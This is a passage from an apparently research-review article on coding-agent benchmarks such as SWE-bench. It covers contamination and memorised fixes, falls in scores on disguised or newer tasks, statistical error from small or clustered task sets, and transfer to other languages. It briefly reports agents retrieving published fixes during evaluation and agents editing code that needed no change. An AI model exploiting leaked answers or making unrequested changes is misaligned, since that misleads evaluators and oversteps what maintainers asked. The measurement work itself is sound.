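Yang and colleagues also tried to measure how often models reproduce the developers' code. Their matching program flagged 3 of 168 answers. Two of the researchers read a sample of the answers and found five that clearly reproduced the fix, only one of which the program had flagged. The team therefore drew no conclusion from the test. The program's misses are a reason for caution about other automatic measures of overlap, including the 35% and 18% above.

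The researchers also checked whether answers could reach agents through training, retrieval during the evaluation, or mistakes in the testing software. They examined nine benchmark setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, and could not rule out any of the three routes for any setup. But they confirmed leaks in only four, all through the testing software and none in the SWE-bench setup. In other evaluations, some agents have retrieved published fixes, and newer protocols prevent this.

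### How far do scores fall without the suspect tasks?

Recall tests show what a model has memorised, but not how much this raises its score. BenchChecker, a method from Wu and colleagues, estimates the increase by removing tasks whose fixes were probably in the model's training data.

It first tests whether the model trained on the project at all. It picks code that recurs in the project and contains a rare word, shows the model the text just before that word, and counts how often the model supplies it exactly. Suppose a model that had never seen the project would succeed with probability *P₀*. The chance of at least *k* successes in *n* attempts is then:

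p = sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × P₀^i × (1 − P₀)^(n − i)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the *n* attempts. If *P₀* is 8%, at least six successes in 20 attempts would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. The actual method also gives more weight to rarer words.

BenchChecker then checks whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. It measures how similar the later code is to the fix and, if the result is unclear, runs the task's tests on the later code. Wu and colleagues tried the whole procedure on three open models whose training data they could inspect. On Verified, it separated seen from unseen tasks with an AUC of about 0.95 and wrongly flagged less than 10% of the unseen ones.

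They then applied it to published results. Every closed model they examined appeared to have trained on all the projects, so the outcome depended on whether each fix was still in the code. The table shows the smallest and largest score falls among the ten best Verified submissions, and the largest fall among the ten best on the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench.

| Benchmark | System | All tasks | Tasks left | Relative fall | Fall in points |
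| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified | TRAE, Doubao-Seed | 394 of 500 (78.8%) | 130 of 174 (74.7%) | 5.2% | 4.1 |
| Verified | OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | 352 of 500 (70.4%) | 108 of 174 (62.1%) | 11.8% | 8.3 |
| Multi-SWE-bench | SWE-agent, Llama 4 | 20 of 128 (15.6%) | 4 of 58 (6.9%) | 55.9% | 8.7 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination affects Multi-SWE-bench much more severely, but the two largest falls are almost equal in percentage points. The 55.9% relative fall looks large because the starting score was low, and it is based on only four successes.

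They also find that the effect has shrunk over time, from a relative fall of 42.5% for GPT-4 in 2023 to 5.2% for Doubao-Seed in 2025. In points, the fall went from 9.5 to 4.1, and GPT-5 still lost 7.4 points. Newer models do seem to depend less on remembered fixes, but the improvement is smaller than the relative figures suggest.

The remaining tasks are also unusual, because developers later removed or rewrote the fixes for them. About 15% were estimated to take more than an hour, compared with 9% of all Verified tasks. If the remaining tasks were reweighted to match the original mix of estimated times, OpenHands would score 65.1% instead of 62.1%, and Doubao-Seed would score 77.6%, 1.2 points below its original result. So a good part of the fall comes from harder tasks. The fall could also understate the inflation, since a model may have read a removed fix in an older copy of the project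 or in a discussion. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover discussions.

### What happens when the project is disguised?

Chen and colleagues kept all the tasks but reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without fixing it. Django's `QuerySet` class, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. A program translated the names in the agent's commands back to the real ones, and the researchers graded the final patch with the usual tests.

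| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Fall in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The researchers ran Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination, so its larger drop in score doesn't show that it relies more on memory than the others. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2 points.

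The agents also needed more steps. For two of the models, more than 80% of the extra steps went into searching, reading and trying out code. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 steps instead of 37 to submit the same patch.

The disguise might make tasks harder even without any loss of familiarity, since a developer would also take longer to realise that a class called `LedgerSuite` handles database queries. To check this, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It resolved 17.27% (19 tasks) both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the fall on Verified came from lost familiarity. However, a fall as steep as the one on Verified would have meant only four or five fewer resolved tasks, a difference that chance could easily hide.

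Even if familiarity explains the whole fall in scores, it includes legitimate knowledge of the project as well as remembered fixes. The test supports the narrower warning that a Verified score overstates how well these agents would do on code they have never seen, such as a company's private system.

### Do newer issues give lower scores?

A model can't have trained on an issue that appeared after its training ended, so two benchmarks use issue dates to limit overlap with training data. The first release of SWE-bench-Live included only issues created between January 2024 and April 2025. This excludes the old SWE-bench tasks, but a model released in 2025 could still have trained on many of the new ones. SWE-rebench marks a score on its leaderboard if any of the issues were created before the model's release. This rule is cautious, since training usually ends months before release.

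SWE-rebench's makers run every model five times in the same simple scaffold, so its scores don't depend on each company's own setup.

| System | Verified | Newer tasks | Source of the newer tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.2% | 19.25% | SWE-bench-Live |
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 35.2% | 21.9% | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
| DeepSeek V3, March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.3% | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
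| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 17.3% | SWE-rebench, 2026 |

The gaps are large, but the newer tasks in SWE-bench-Live also have longer fixes, with a median length more than three times that in Verified. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenHands resolved 48% of the Live tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but less than 10% of those whose fix changed more than a hundred lines.

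Two other results from Live suggest that memorisation isn't the main cause. The success rate stayed fairly steady across issues from early 2024 to early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, so it could have trained on the older issues but few of the latest, yet it did no better on the older ones. The agent also resolved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from projects that SWE-bench uses, compared with 18.89% of the other tasks. That difference could be chance, and it is far smaller than the gap between Verified and Live.

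The two versions of DeepSeek V3 provide better evidence that something specific to Verified can raise a score. The March 2025 version scored 4.5 points higher than its predecessor on Verified but did no better on the fresh tasks. If the update had improved bug fixing in general, both scores should have risen. Contamination or training on tasks that resemble SWE-bench could explain why only the Verified score rose.

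A lower score on later tasks doesn't always mean that a model memorised the earlier ones, either. GPT-4.1 resolved 31.1% of SWE-rebench's January 2025 tasks and 26.7% of those from March and April, the only noticeable decline among the 13 models that Badertdinov and colleagues tested. But its training data ended in June 2024, before any of these tasks existed, according to OpenAI documentation cited by Yang and colleagues. The later tasks were probably harder for this model.

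### What fresh tasks cost

By June 2026, the SWE-rebench leaderboard had 860 Python tasks with ready-made environments (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*). Its makers add new tasks over time, and each batch tests the models on different tasks. The January 2026 results below come from the news site AI-Radar, and the February results come from a later AI-Radar report.

| Model | January 2026 (48 tasks) | February 2026 (57 tasks) |
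| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% |

Every model scored at least 13 points higher in February than in January, so the February tasks must have been easier. GLM-5 went from almost ten points behind Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.5 points behind. With only 48 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of up to 14 points in either direction. Scores from the same batch are easier to compare because all the models face the same tasks, but comparing a new model's February score with an old model's January score would make easier tasks look like progress. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that the next update combined March, April and part of May into one batch of 110 tasks. A larger batch gives steadier scores, but the tasks are older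 by the time the results come out.

Zhang and colleagues planned monthly updates for SWE-bench-Live as well. The version that Lu and colleagues measured in 2026 drew on 156 repositories, up from 93 in the first release. The comparison with Verified above still relies on a model from early 2025.

New tasks also get less human checking. For the first SWE-rebench collection, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model on the annotators' judgements from SWE-bench Verified and used it to label each task. On 413 held-out examples, the model agreed with the annotators 67% of the time on whether the tests were fair and 79% on whether the issue was clear. About 80% of the issues had the same clarity label, so a program that always gave that label would have done about as well. The team acknowledges that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower scores on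 fresh tasks even if contamination had no effect.

Careful human checking would make the tasks fairer, but it takes time. Multi-SWE-bench took its annotators about a year, long enough that the next generation of models could have trained on the fixes.

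## How much can be inferred from a small reproducible set?

AgentIssue-Bench has 50 tasks, and the SWE-rebench batches of January and February 2026 had 48 and 57. A score from so few tasks can mislead because of chance, because tasks from the same project resemble each other, or because the issues that became tasks differ from those that didn't. Adding tasks reduces the error from chance, and drawing them from more projects reduces the error from resemblance. Neither corrects the third error if the builders can only add issues of the kind they already have.

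### How far chance can move a score

Suppose an agent would solve 30% of a very large pool of issues, and a benchmark contains a random sample from that pool. The agent's score will usually differ a little from 30%. The standard error gives the typical size of the difference, where *p* is the true rate and *n* the number of tasks:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

| Tasks | Standard error | Range that contains 95% of scores |
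| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 6.5 points | 17 to 43% |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 26 to 34% |
| 2,294 | 1.0 point | 28 to 32% |

Halving the sampling error takes four times as many tasks. The Wilson interval is a standard formula for estimating a range for the true solve rate from an observed score. In the first version of AgentIssue-Bench, at least one agent solved 15 of the 50 tasks, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 19% to 44%.

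Running an agent again on the same tasks reduces a different error, the variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run chosen. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their calculations imply that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

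Repeated runs all use the same tasks, so they can't show how much a score would change with different tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) therefore gives two intervals, one based on how much scores vary between its 100 tasks and the other on how much they vary between five runs. Rahardja and colleagues calculated their error margins from three runs of each agent, so the margins measure only how consistent the agents were on those 50 issues. An agent that solved the same five issues every time would have a margin of zero, even if its score on another 50 issues would be very different.

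*DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, reports an interval based on tasks, which assumes that the bugs are independent random draws from the incidents the benchmark represents. But GitHub issues from a few projects are not independent, and the filters make the selection non-random.

### Tasks from the same project

Issues from one project share its code, its conventions and its test style, so an agent that solves one Django issue is more likely to solve another. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between projects rather than within them. Survey researchers, who have the same problem when they interview several people from one street, correct for it with the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the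 usual approximation, where *m* is the average number of tasks per project:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 projects, an average of about 42 each. If ρ is 0.05, an illustrative value, the design effect is about 3.03 and the 500 tasks are as informative as about 165 independent ones. The standard error at a 30% success rate then rises from 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points.

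| Benchmark | Tasks | Projects | Design effect if ρ = 0.05 | Equivalent independent tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | 3.0 | 165 |
| SWE-bench, full | 2,294 | 12 | 10.5 | 218 |
| SWE-bench-Live, 2026 | 1,000 | 156 | 1.3 | 787 |

The full SWE-bench has more than four times as many tasks as Verified but is equivalent to only about a third more independent tasks. With 12 projects and this ρ, no number of tasks could be equivalent to more than 240 independent ones. The real figure is lower still, because the formula works best when projects contribute similar numbers of tasks. Django supplies 850 of the 2,294, and the average task belongs to a project with 451 tasks. Using 451 for *m* gives the equivalent of only 98 independent tasks. The reduction is much smaller for AgentIssue-Bench, whose 50 tasks would be equivalent to about 45 independent ones if they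 came evenly from the 16 agent systems.

We don't know the right ρ for every agent, but 0.05 is not unreasonably high. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs on Verified and found that the project explains 7% of the variation in task difficulty. The share would be somewhat lower for the pass-or-fail results of a single run, because luck adds variation within each project. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of coding-agent sessions, reports ρ values from 0.08 to 0.16 for three other outcomes. If ρ were 0.155, Verified would give about as much information as 68 independent tasks.

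The correction can change a conclusion. Yang and colleagues resampled pairs of tasks and got an interval of −3 to +23 points for GPT-4.1's 10-point lead on Verified tasks. When they also resampled the ten projects, the interval widened to −13 to +33.

In *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a different scaffold raised Qwen3.6's score on SWE-bench Verified by 17.2 points. The gain came from six of the 11 projects, while the other five showed no difference. A test that counted each project as one observation gave p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. On SWE-bench Pro the gain was smaller, 13.0 points, but appeared in all 11 projects, and the same test gave p = 0.006.

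This correction matters for claims about projects that are not in the benchmark, but it isn't needed to predict how an agent will do on future Django and SymPy issues.

### What happens to the issues nobody could reproduce

Both corrections start from the tasks in the benchmark. To estimate how many of all the reported issues an agent would solve, a reader also needs its success rate on the issues that were left out. Let *c* be the share of issues that the builders could reproduce:

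rate over all issues = c × p(reproducible) + (1 − c) × p(not reproducible)

For AgentIssue-Bench, *c* is 50 of 201, or 24.9%, and p(reproducible) was 30% for the agents combined in the first version. No test measures p(not reproducible), but it is still meaningful because developers fixed all 201 issues, so a patch for any of them can be right or wrong even if no test can show it.

Without any assumption about the other 151 issues, the results give only a range for the solve rate over all 201. The rate would be 7.5% (15 of 201) if the agents solved none of the 151, and 82.6% (166 of 201) if they solved all of them. The ends of that range are 75 percentage points apart because 75% of the issues were not reproduced. More runs, better agents or a perfect grading program would not narrow it.

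Rahardja and colleagues name the benchmark's size as the main limit on how general their findings are, and they plan to extend it. A larger benchmark would reduce the error from chance, but the bounds would stay 75 points apart if they again reproduced a quarter of the issues they tried.

The benchmark's own results have little effect on these bounds. In the first version, the best single agent solved 12.67% of the tasks, which gives bounds of 3.2% and 78.3%. In the final version by Rahardja and colleagues, the best agent solved 4.67%, which gives 1.2% and 76.3%. The score fell by almost two thirds, but the upper bound fell by only two percentage points. The 30% figure for all agents together comes from the first version, and the matching figure for the final one is probably lower.

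Large benchmarks have the same problem. SWE-bench kept 2,294 of the 11,407 candidates that had a linked issue and a changed test file. An agent that resolved 90% of those tasks could resolve anywhere from 18% to 98% of all the candidates.

An agent is unlikely to solve none or all of the missing issues, so a reader can narrow the bounds by assuming, for example, that agents do no better on issues that people failed to reproduce than on those they reproduced. The rate for AgentIssue-Bench would then lie between 7.5 and 30%. This assumption is plausible for bugs that appear only now and then, which are also hard to diagnose. It is doubtful for issues that became irreproducible because an outside service changed, since their fixes can be as simple as CAMEL's change to its Wikipedia search.

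Checking even a modest sample of the missing issues would be much better than relying on assumptions about them. Suppose the agents wrote patches for a random 30 of the 151 issues and reviewers compared each patch with the developers' fix. If six of the 30 were correct, the estimated rate over all 201 issues would be about 22%, with a margin of roughly 10 points either way. Reviewers who can't run a test will make some mistakes, and each issue would take considerable effort. But the sample would narrow the range from 75 points to about 20, which no number of extra reproducible tasks could do.

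### Reweighting by category

The cheaper and more common remedy is to adjust the weights. Utility issues, which the agents handled best, are over-represented in the 50 tasks. Reweighting assigns each category its share of the original 201 issues:

| Category | Tasks that at least one agent solved | Issues before filtering | Expected successes among those issues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | 0 of 2 | 15 | 0.0 |
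| Model operation | 2 of 11 | 64 | 11.6 |
| Tools | 3 of 9 | 37 | 12.3 |
| Memory | 1 of 8 | 29 | 3.6 |
| Utilities | 8 of 14 | 42 | 24.0 |
| Workflow | 1 of 6 | 14 | 2.3 |
| All | 15 of 50 | 201 | 53.9 |

Dividing 53.9 by 201 gives 26.8%, hence the fall of about three points mentioned earlier. This estimate holds only if the reproduced issues are typical of their category.

A bug's behaviour can affect both how easy it is to reproduce and how easy it is to fix. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes the same problem in studies that rely on human raters, where a factor such as language skill can influence both who drops out and how they rate. The intermittent bugs missing from AgentIssue-Bench are probably harder to fix than the other bugs in their category, and weighting by category can't correct for that.

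The numbers are also sensitive to the outcome of a single task. If an agent had solved one of the two model-provider tasks, the reweighted rate would be 30.6% instead of 26.8%, which would cancel the whole adjustment.

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reweighted the scores of 134 submissions on SWE-bench Verified so that each of the 12 projects counted equally. Scores moved by up to 12 points. Of the two leading submissions, Live-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 79.2 to 76.8%, behind TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, which fell from 78.8 to 78.0%. Neither order is the true one, because the original scores weight every issue equally and the new ones weight every project equally. The data can't show which of the two is better under either weighting, since their intervals run from 69 to 83% and from 69 to 85%.

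Huang could reweight because every submission had results in every project. In another benchmark, AgentRewardBench, one of the four agents had no runs in a group of visual tasks, so Huang treats any comparison that includes that group as unsupported by the data. Irreproducible issues have no results for any agent, so reweighting can't account for them.

### Which tasks count for more than which model

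How much does the choice of tasks matter compared with the choice of agent? Dan and colleagues measured this on SWE-Bench Pro V2 by running three open-weight models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks, 5,778 runs in all. They then divided the variation in outcomes, solved or failed, among its sources:

| Source | Share of the variation |
| --- | --- |
| Which task it was | 31.7% |
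| Which model | 2.65% |
| Which scaffold | 0.29% |
| Which combination of model and scaffold | 0.36% |
| Everything else | 65.0% |

The task explains about 12 times as much of the variation in scores as the model does, so a filter that changes the mix of tasks can easily change a score more than switching models does. "Everything else" includes both luck and the fact that some tasks suit one model better than another, and these can't be separated with only one counted attempt per combination of task and model.

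These shares depend on which systems Dan and colleagues compared. All nine combinations solved between 84.1% and 97.7% of the tasks, and the models' share would be larger if one of the models had been weak. The scaffold's share would also be larger in other comparisons. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of public SWE-bench results, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of Verified's 500 tasks, depending on which of nine scaffolds it ran in. Even within V2, Inkling's score varied by 7.5 points between scaffolds, while GLM-5.3's varied by 0.9.

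The Hard split of V2 shows how choosing tasks by their results can affect a comparison between models. A task qualified if at least two of five model families failed it. Of the 54 candidates, 51 remained after expert review. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were practically tied on the other 591 tasks, solving about 576 and 579. On the 51 Hard tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 46 and Gemini solved 30.

The gap between GPT-6 Astra's 90.2% and Gemini's 58.8% on the 51 Hard tasks is unlikely to be chance. GPT-6 Astra failed only five of the tasks, so Gemini can have solved at most five that GPT-6 Astra didn't. Even if it solved all five, the chance of so lopsided a result between equally good systems is about 0.25%. But the scores don't estimate success rates on hard issues in general, because the tasks were selected from those that certain models had failed, and using other models would have produced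 a different set. Some of those failures may also have come from unclear instructions, since engineers edited 39 of the 51 tasks after the selection.

Removing the easy tasks makes the gap between two models look larger without adding evidence that one is better. GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini by 2.0 points on all 642 tasks and by 31.4 on the Hard ones, but both gaps come mostly from the same few tasks. Liu and colleagues compared the top thirty submissions on Verified, first on all tasks and then on only the 209 on which the top twenty disagreed. The spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but there was still no statistically significant difference between any submission and the next one in the ranking.

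### What a small set can support

A small set can show that one agent is better than another on the same tasks. McNemar's test uses only the tasks that one agent solves and the other fails, and checks whether they favour one agent more than coin tosses would. If one agent solves six tasks that the other fails and the reverse never happens, p is 0.03. On a 50-task benchmark, that is a difference of 12 percentage points. If the results were not paired by task, two agents scoring near 30% would need to be about 18 points apart for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

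A lead of six tasks is enough to separate two submissions only if the leader solved every task on which their results differ. Liu and colleagues found that the results of neighbouring submissions near the top of Verified typically differed on 61 tasks, so one would need to lead by about 15, but the typical lead was one. The test separated none of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty. On the full SWE-bench, where the 24 submissions scored from 0.2% to 52.6%, it separated 14 of the 23 neighbouring pairs.

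Few tasks are needed to compare agents whose abilities differ widely. Bulut simulated a test that picks each next task to match the agent's estimated ability, and the estimates from 25 tasks had a correlation of 0.98 with those from all 500. The agents' scores ranged from 0.4% to 79.2%, and the method needs difficulty estimates from many earlier runs. It predicts only how an agent would do on Verified, so its results also reflect how Verified's tasks were selected. *DeltaSelect* (2026), which chooses a small part of a benchmark, has the same restriction. Its subset is for comparing a new version of an agent with the old one on the chosen tasks, and it leaves untested some of the abilities that the full benchmark tests.

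Comparing models is harder than comparing complete agents. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 agent benchmarks, including a 50-task version of Verified. It measures reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that differences in score reflect only lasting differences between the things compared. Fixed combinations of model and scaffold reached 0.94 to 0.99. For models regardless of scaffold, reliability was between 0.15 and 0.84, and adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10, because the benchmarks had too few scaffolds. On the 50-task version of Verified, 24 models appeared in only 26 combinations.

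A ranking on reproducible tasks may also not hold for other issues. In AgentIssue-Bench's first version, each of the three agents solved two to four issues that the other two did not, and no issue was solved by all three. Because the agents solved such different issues, another selection could have put a different agent first.

One success shows that agents can sometimes solve a kind of problem, provided that somebody has checked the patch. In AgentIssue-Bench, agents solved two model-operation issues, which shows that they can sometimes fix bugs in how a system handles a model. We can infer much less from a lack of successes. No agent solved either of the two model-provider tasks, but zero out of two is compatible with a true success rate as high as 78%. Zero out of 50 would still be compatible with a rate of almost 6%.

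Small sets are also good for finding out why agents fail, because people can read every run. In AgentIssue-Bench, the agents' patches changed the same file as the developers' fix in fewer than 26% of cases and the same function in fewer than 19%. Most attempts therefore went wrong before the agent had written any code, although a fix in another place can sometimes be correct. In the V2 runs, the median failed attempt produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one, so agents that failed mostly kept working instead of giving up. Agents that ran tests after their last edit had about twice the odds of success, though that may be partly because easier tasks leave more time for testing. Fifty issues can reveal such patterns, but how often each occurs among the issues users report again depends on the 151 that nobody could reproduce.

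## Do the scores carry over to other repair work?

In a typical SWE-bench task, an agent gets a report of one unsolved problem in a popular Python library, and its fix counts if it passes the tests. Researchers have varied each of these conditions, and scores have usually fallen. Lower scores don't always mean that repair ability fails to carry over, because the new tasks often need longer fixes or are graded more strictly. The most informative experiments change only one condition, but few researchers have been able to do that.

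### Small packages and whole applications

Vergopoulos and colleagues applied SWE-bench's rules to a much wider range of Python projects. They used SetUpAgent, their system for installing old code, to build SWEE-Bench, which has 885 tasks from 366 packages, with at most ten from each. Its median project has 365 stars on GitHub, compared with about 16,000 for SWE-bench. Their other benchmark, SWA-Bench, has 535 tasks from 44 applications. Unlike SWE-bench's libraries, these are programs that people run directly.

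| Average per task | SWE-bench | SWEE-Bench (packages) | SWA-Bench (applications) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words in the issue | 181 | 125 | 240 |
| Error messages in the issue | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Files changed by the fix | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Lines changed by the fix | 41 | 170 | 104 |
| Lines in the codebase | 321,000 | 14,800 | 112,000 |

Vergopoulos and colleagues describe the new reports as lower in quality. Reports about small packages are about a third shorter than SWE-bench's. Reports about applications are longer and contain more code, but they don't name the files that need changing any more often. The number of words in a report had no clear relation to whether an agent succeeded. Agents succeeded more often when the report named the right files, and less often when the developers' fix was long.

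The researchers ran the agents on 535 tasks from each benchmark:

| Agent | Model | SWE-bench | SWEE-Bench | SWA-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o-mini | 4.6% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| AutoCodeRover | GPT-4o-mini | 8.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| AutoCodeRover | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 12.9% | 10.8% |
| AutoCodeRover | GPT-4o | 16.6% | 15.1% | 10.2% |

GPT-4o-mini's scores barely differ, but this is weak evidence of generality. The model solves so few tasks that they are probably only the easiest ones, which every benchmark has. The "up to 40% lower" success rate in the paper's abstract refers to GPT-4o, which falls from 16.6% to 10.2% on applications. That 6.4-point fall is probably too large to be chance, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's 2.8-point fall could easily be chance.

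The scores carried over better to the small packages, where no model lost more than 1.5 points, although the fixes are about four times as long. The much smaller codebases give an agent less code to search, which may have made up for the longer fixes.

Contamination could partly explain why GPT-4o scored lower on application tasks than on SWE-bench. It resolved 12.2% of the application tasks from before its training cutoff and 7.2% of the later ones (one-sided p = 0.027). But the researchers made six such comparisons, and at least one result that strong would appear by chance about 15% of the time. GPT-4o also scored lower on the older application tasks than on SWE-bench, so the longer fixes that application tasks need probably matter too.

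### Other programming languages

*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), from ByteDance, has 1,632 tasks from 39 projects in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. Annotators screened them much as OpenAI's developers had screened Verified, and estimated how long each fix would take. The researchers used Verified for the Python scores.

OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, resolved 52.2% of the Python tasks, the most of any combination tested. The same combination resolved 21.9% of tasks in Java, 15.9% in Rust, 14.7% in C++, 8.6% in C, 7.5% in Go, 5.1% in JavaScript and 2.2% in TypeScript.

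Part of the difference comes from the mix of tasks. Annotators put 37% of the new tasks at more than an hour, compared with 9% in Verified. The table pools the published results for SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet across the seven languages:

| Estimated time | Python tasks | Resolved | Tasks in the other languages | Resolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 61.9% | 374 | 17.4% |
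| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 40.6% | 650 | 8.5% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 6.7% | 608 | 2.8% |
| All | 500 | 45.8% | 1,632 | 8.4% |

If Verified had the same mix of time estimates as the tasks in other languages, its score would fall from 45.8% to about 33%. The mix accounts for about 13 of the 37 points between Python and the rest. The other 24 points are a gap between tasks that people expected to take the same time.

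Language alone does not explain those 24 points. The agents had been designed for Python, and the researchers had to fix them before they worked with other languages. OpenHands, for example, turned tabs into spaces when it displayed changes, which made its patches unusable, especially in Go. Some of these problems may have remained. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 2.2% of the TypeScript tasks in OpenHands but 11.2% in SWE-agent, a difference that the model's skill in TypeScript cannot explain.

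In several of the languages, most tasks also come from a single project. GitHub's command-line program supplied 397 of the 428 Go tasks, and Svelte, a tool for building websites, supplied 272 of the 356 JavaScript tasks. A low Go score may be due as much to difficulty with that one program as to difficulty with Go.

*Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (Xiang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies Rust more closely, using a benchmark of 500 hand-screened tasks from 34 projects. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet again did best among the four existing agents, resolving 21.2%. The developers' fixes average 139.9 lines, compared with 14.3 in Verified. All four agents did about equally well on tasks that a patch of up to 15 lines could solve, and OpenHands gained its lead on tasks that needed longer patches.

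The researchers also checked whether the agent could reproduce the reported problem. OpenHands failed to do so on 44.5% of the tasks, and in about half of these failures it had set up the test project's dependencies wrongly. When the researchers removed the reproduction step altogether, the resolution rate fell by 42%, to roughly 12%, so agents sometimes fix a bug that they have never seen happen. This suggests that OpenHands could have solved some of the tasks where it failed to reproduce the problem, although Xiang and colleagues conclude that it could not.

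Xiang and colleagues then built RustForger, an agent designed for Rust that prepares a separate project for reproducing the bug and records which functions run. With the same model, it resolved 28.6%, a gain of 7.4 points. This supports the view that some of the gap between languages came from tools made for Python.

These figures describe models from early 2025, and the strongest current models seem to have little trouble with other languages when the instructions are clear. SWE-Bench Pro V2 includes many Go tasks, and Claude Opus 5 failed only four of the benchmark's 642 tasks.

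### Reports that need no change

SWE-bench's filters require a test that fails on the old code, so they exclude any report of a problem that somebody has already fixed. Maintainers should respond to these reports by leaving the code alone, and they see many of them, because users file duplicates and developers fix a bug without closing every issue about it.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) tested this with FixedBench, which uses 200 tasks from Verified with the reference patch already applied. Agents received the original report and could see the project's history, where the fix was the latest commit. They could add tests or comments, but any change to the working code counted as a failure.

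Five models in four scaffolds made needless changes in 35 to 65% of cases. The wording of the request had a large effect. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent correctly left the code alone:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The issue text only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
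| Reproduce the issue, and make no changes if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Asking the agent to reproduce the issue was not enough to prevent unnecessary changes. In about 80% of runs under each of the last two instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was already fixed, but it left the code unchanged much more often when the instruction said that doing nothing was acceptable. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to think made no significant difference.

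The last instruction did not reduce the number of real bugs the agents fixed on Verified, but it made them too passive when a fix was incomplete. For 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues first applied a faulty patch written by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano. With only the issue text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the faulty code alone in 70.7% of cases and resolved 8.7% of the tasks, compared with 27.3% when it started from the untouched code. Adding the last instruction raised the share of cases in which it left the faulty code alone to 81.3%.

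This is some of the clearest evidence that SWE-bench scores don't carry over, because the projects, the reports and the models stay the same and only the state of the code changes. Longer fixes can't explain the result. The grading is strict, and a redundant safety check counts as a failure even if it does no harm. In almost half of the failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent made a change with no real effect, but in a much larger share it changed code unrelated to the report. Every SWE-bench task needs a patch, so a maintainer can't tell from a high score whether an agent will recognise a report that needs none.

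The benchmarks also start after a user has noticed the problem, so an agent that repairs described bugs well may still be poor at finding them. *Active-SWE* (2026) removes the report and asks agents to find and fix bugs by inspecting the repository, in 1,663 tasks covering several languages.

### Patches that a maintainer would accept

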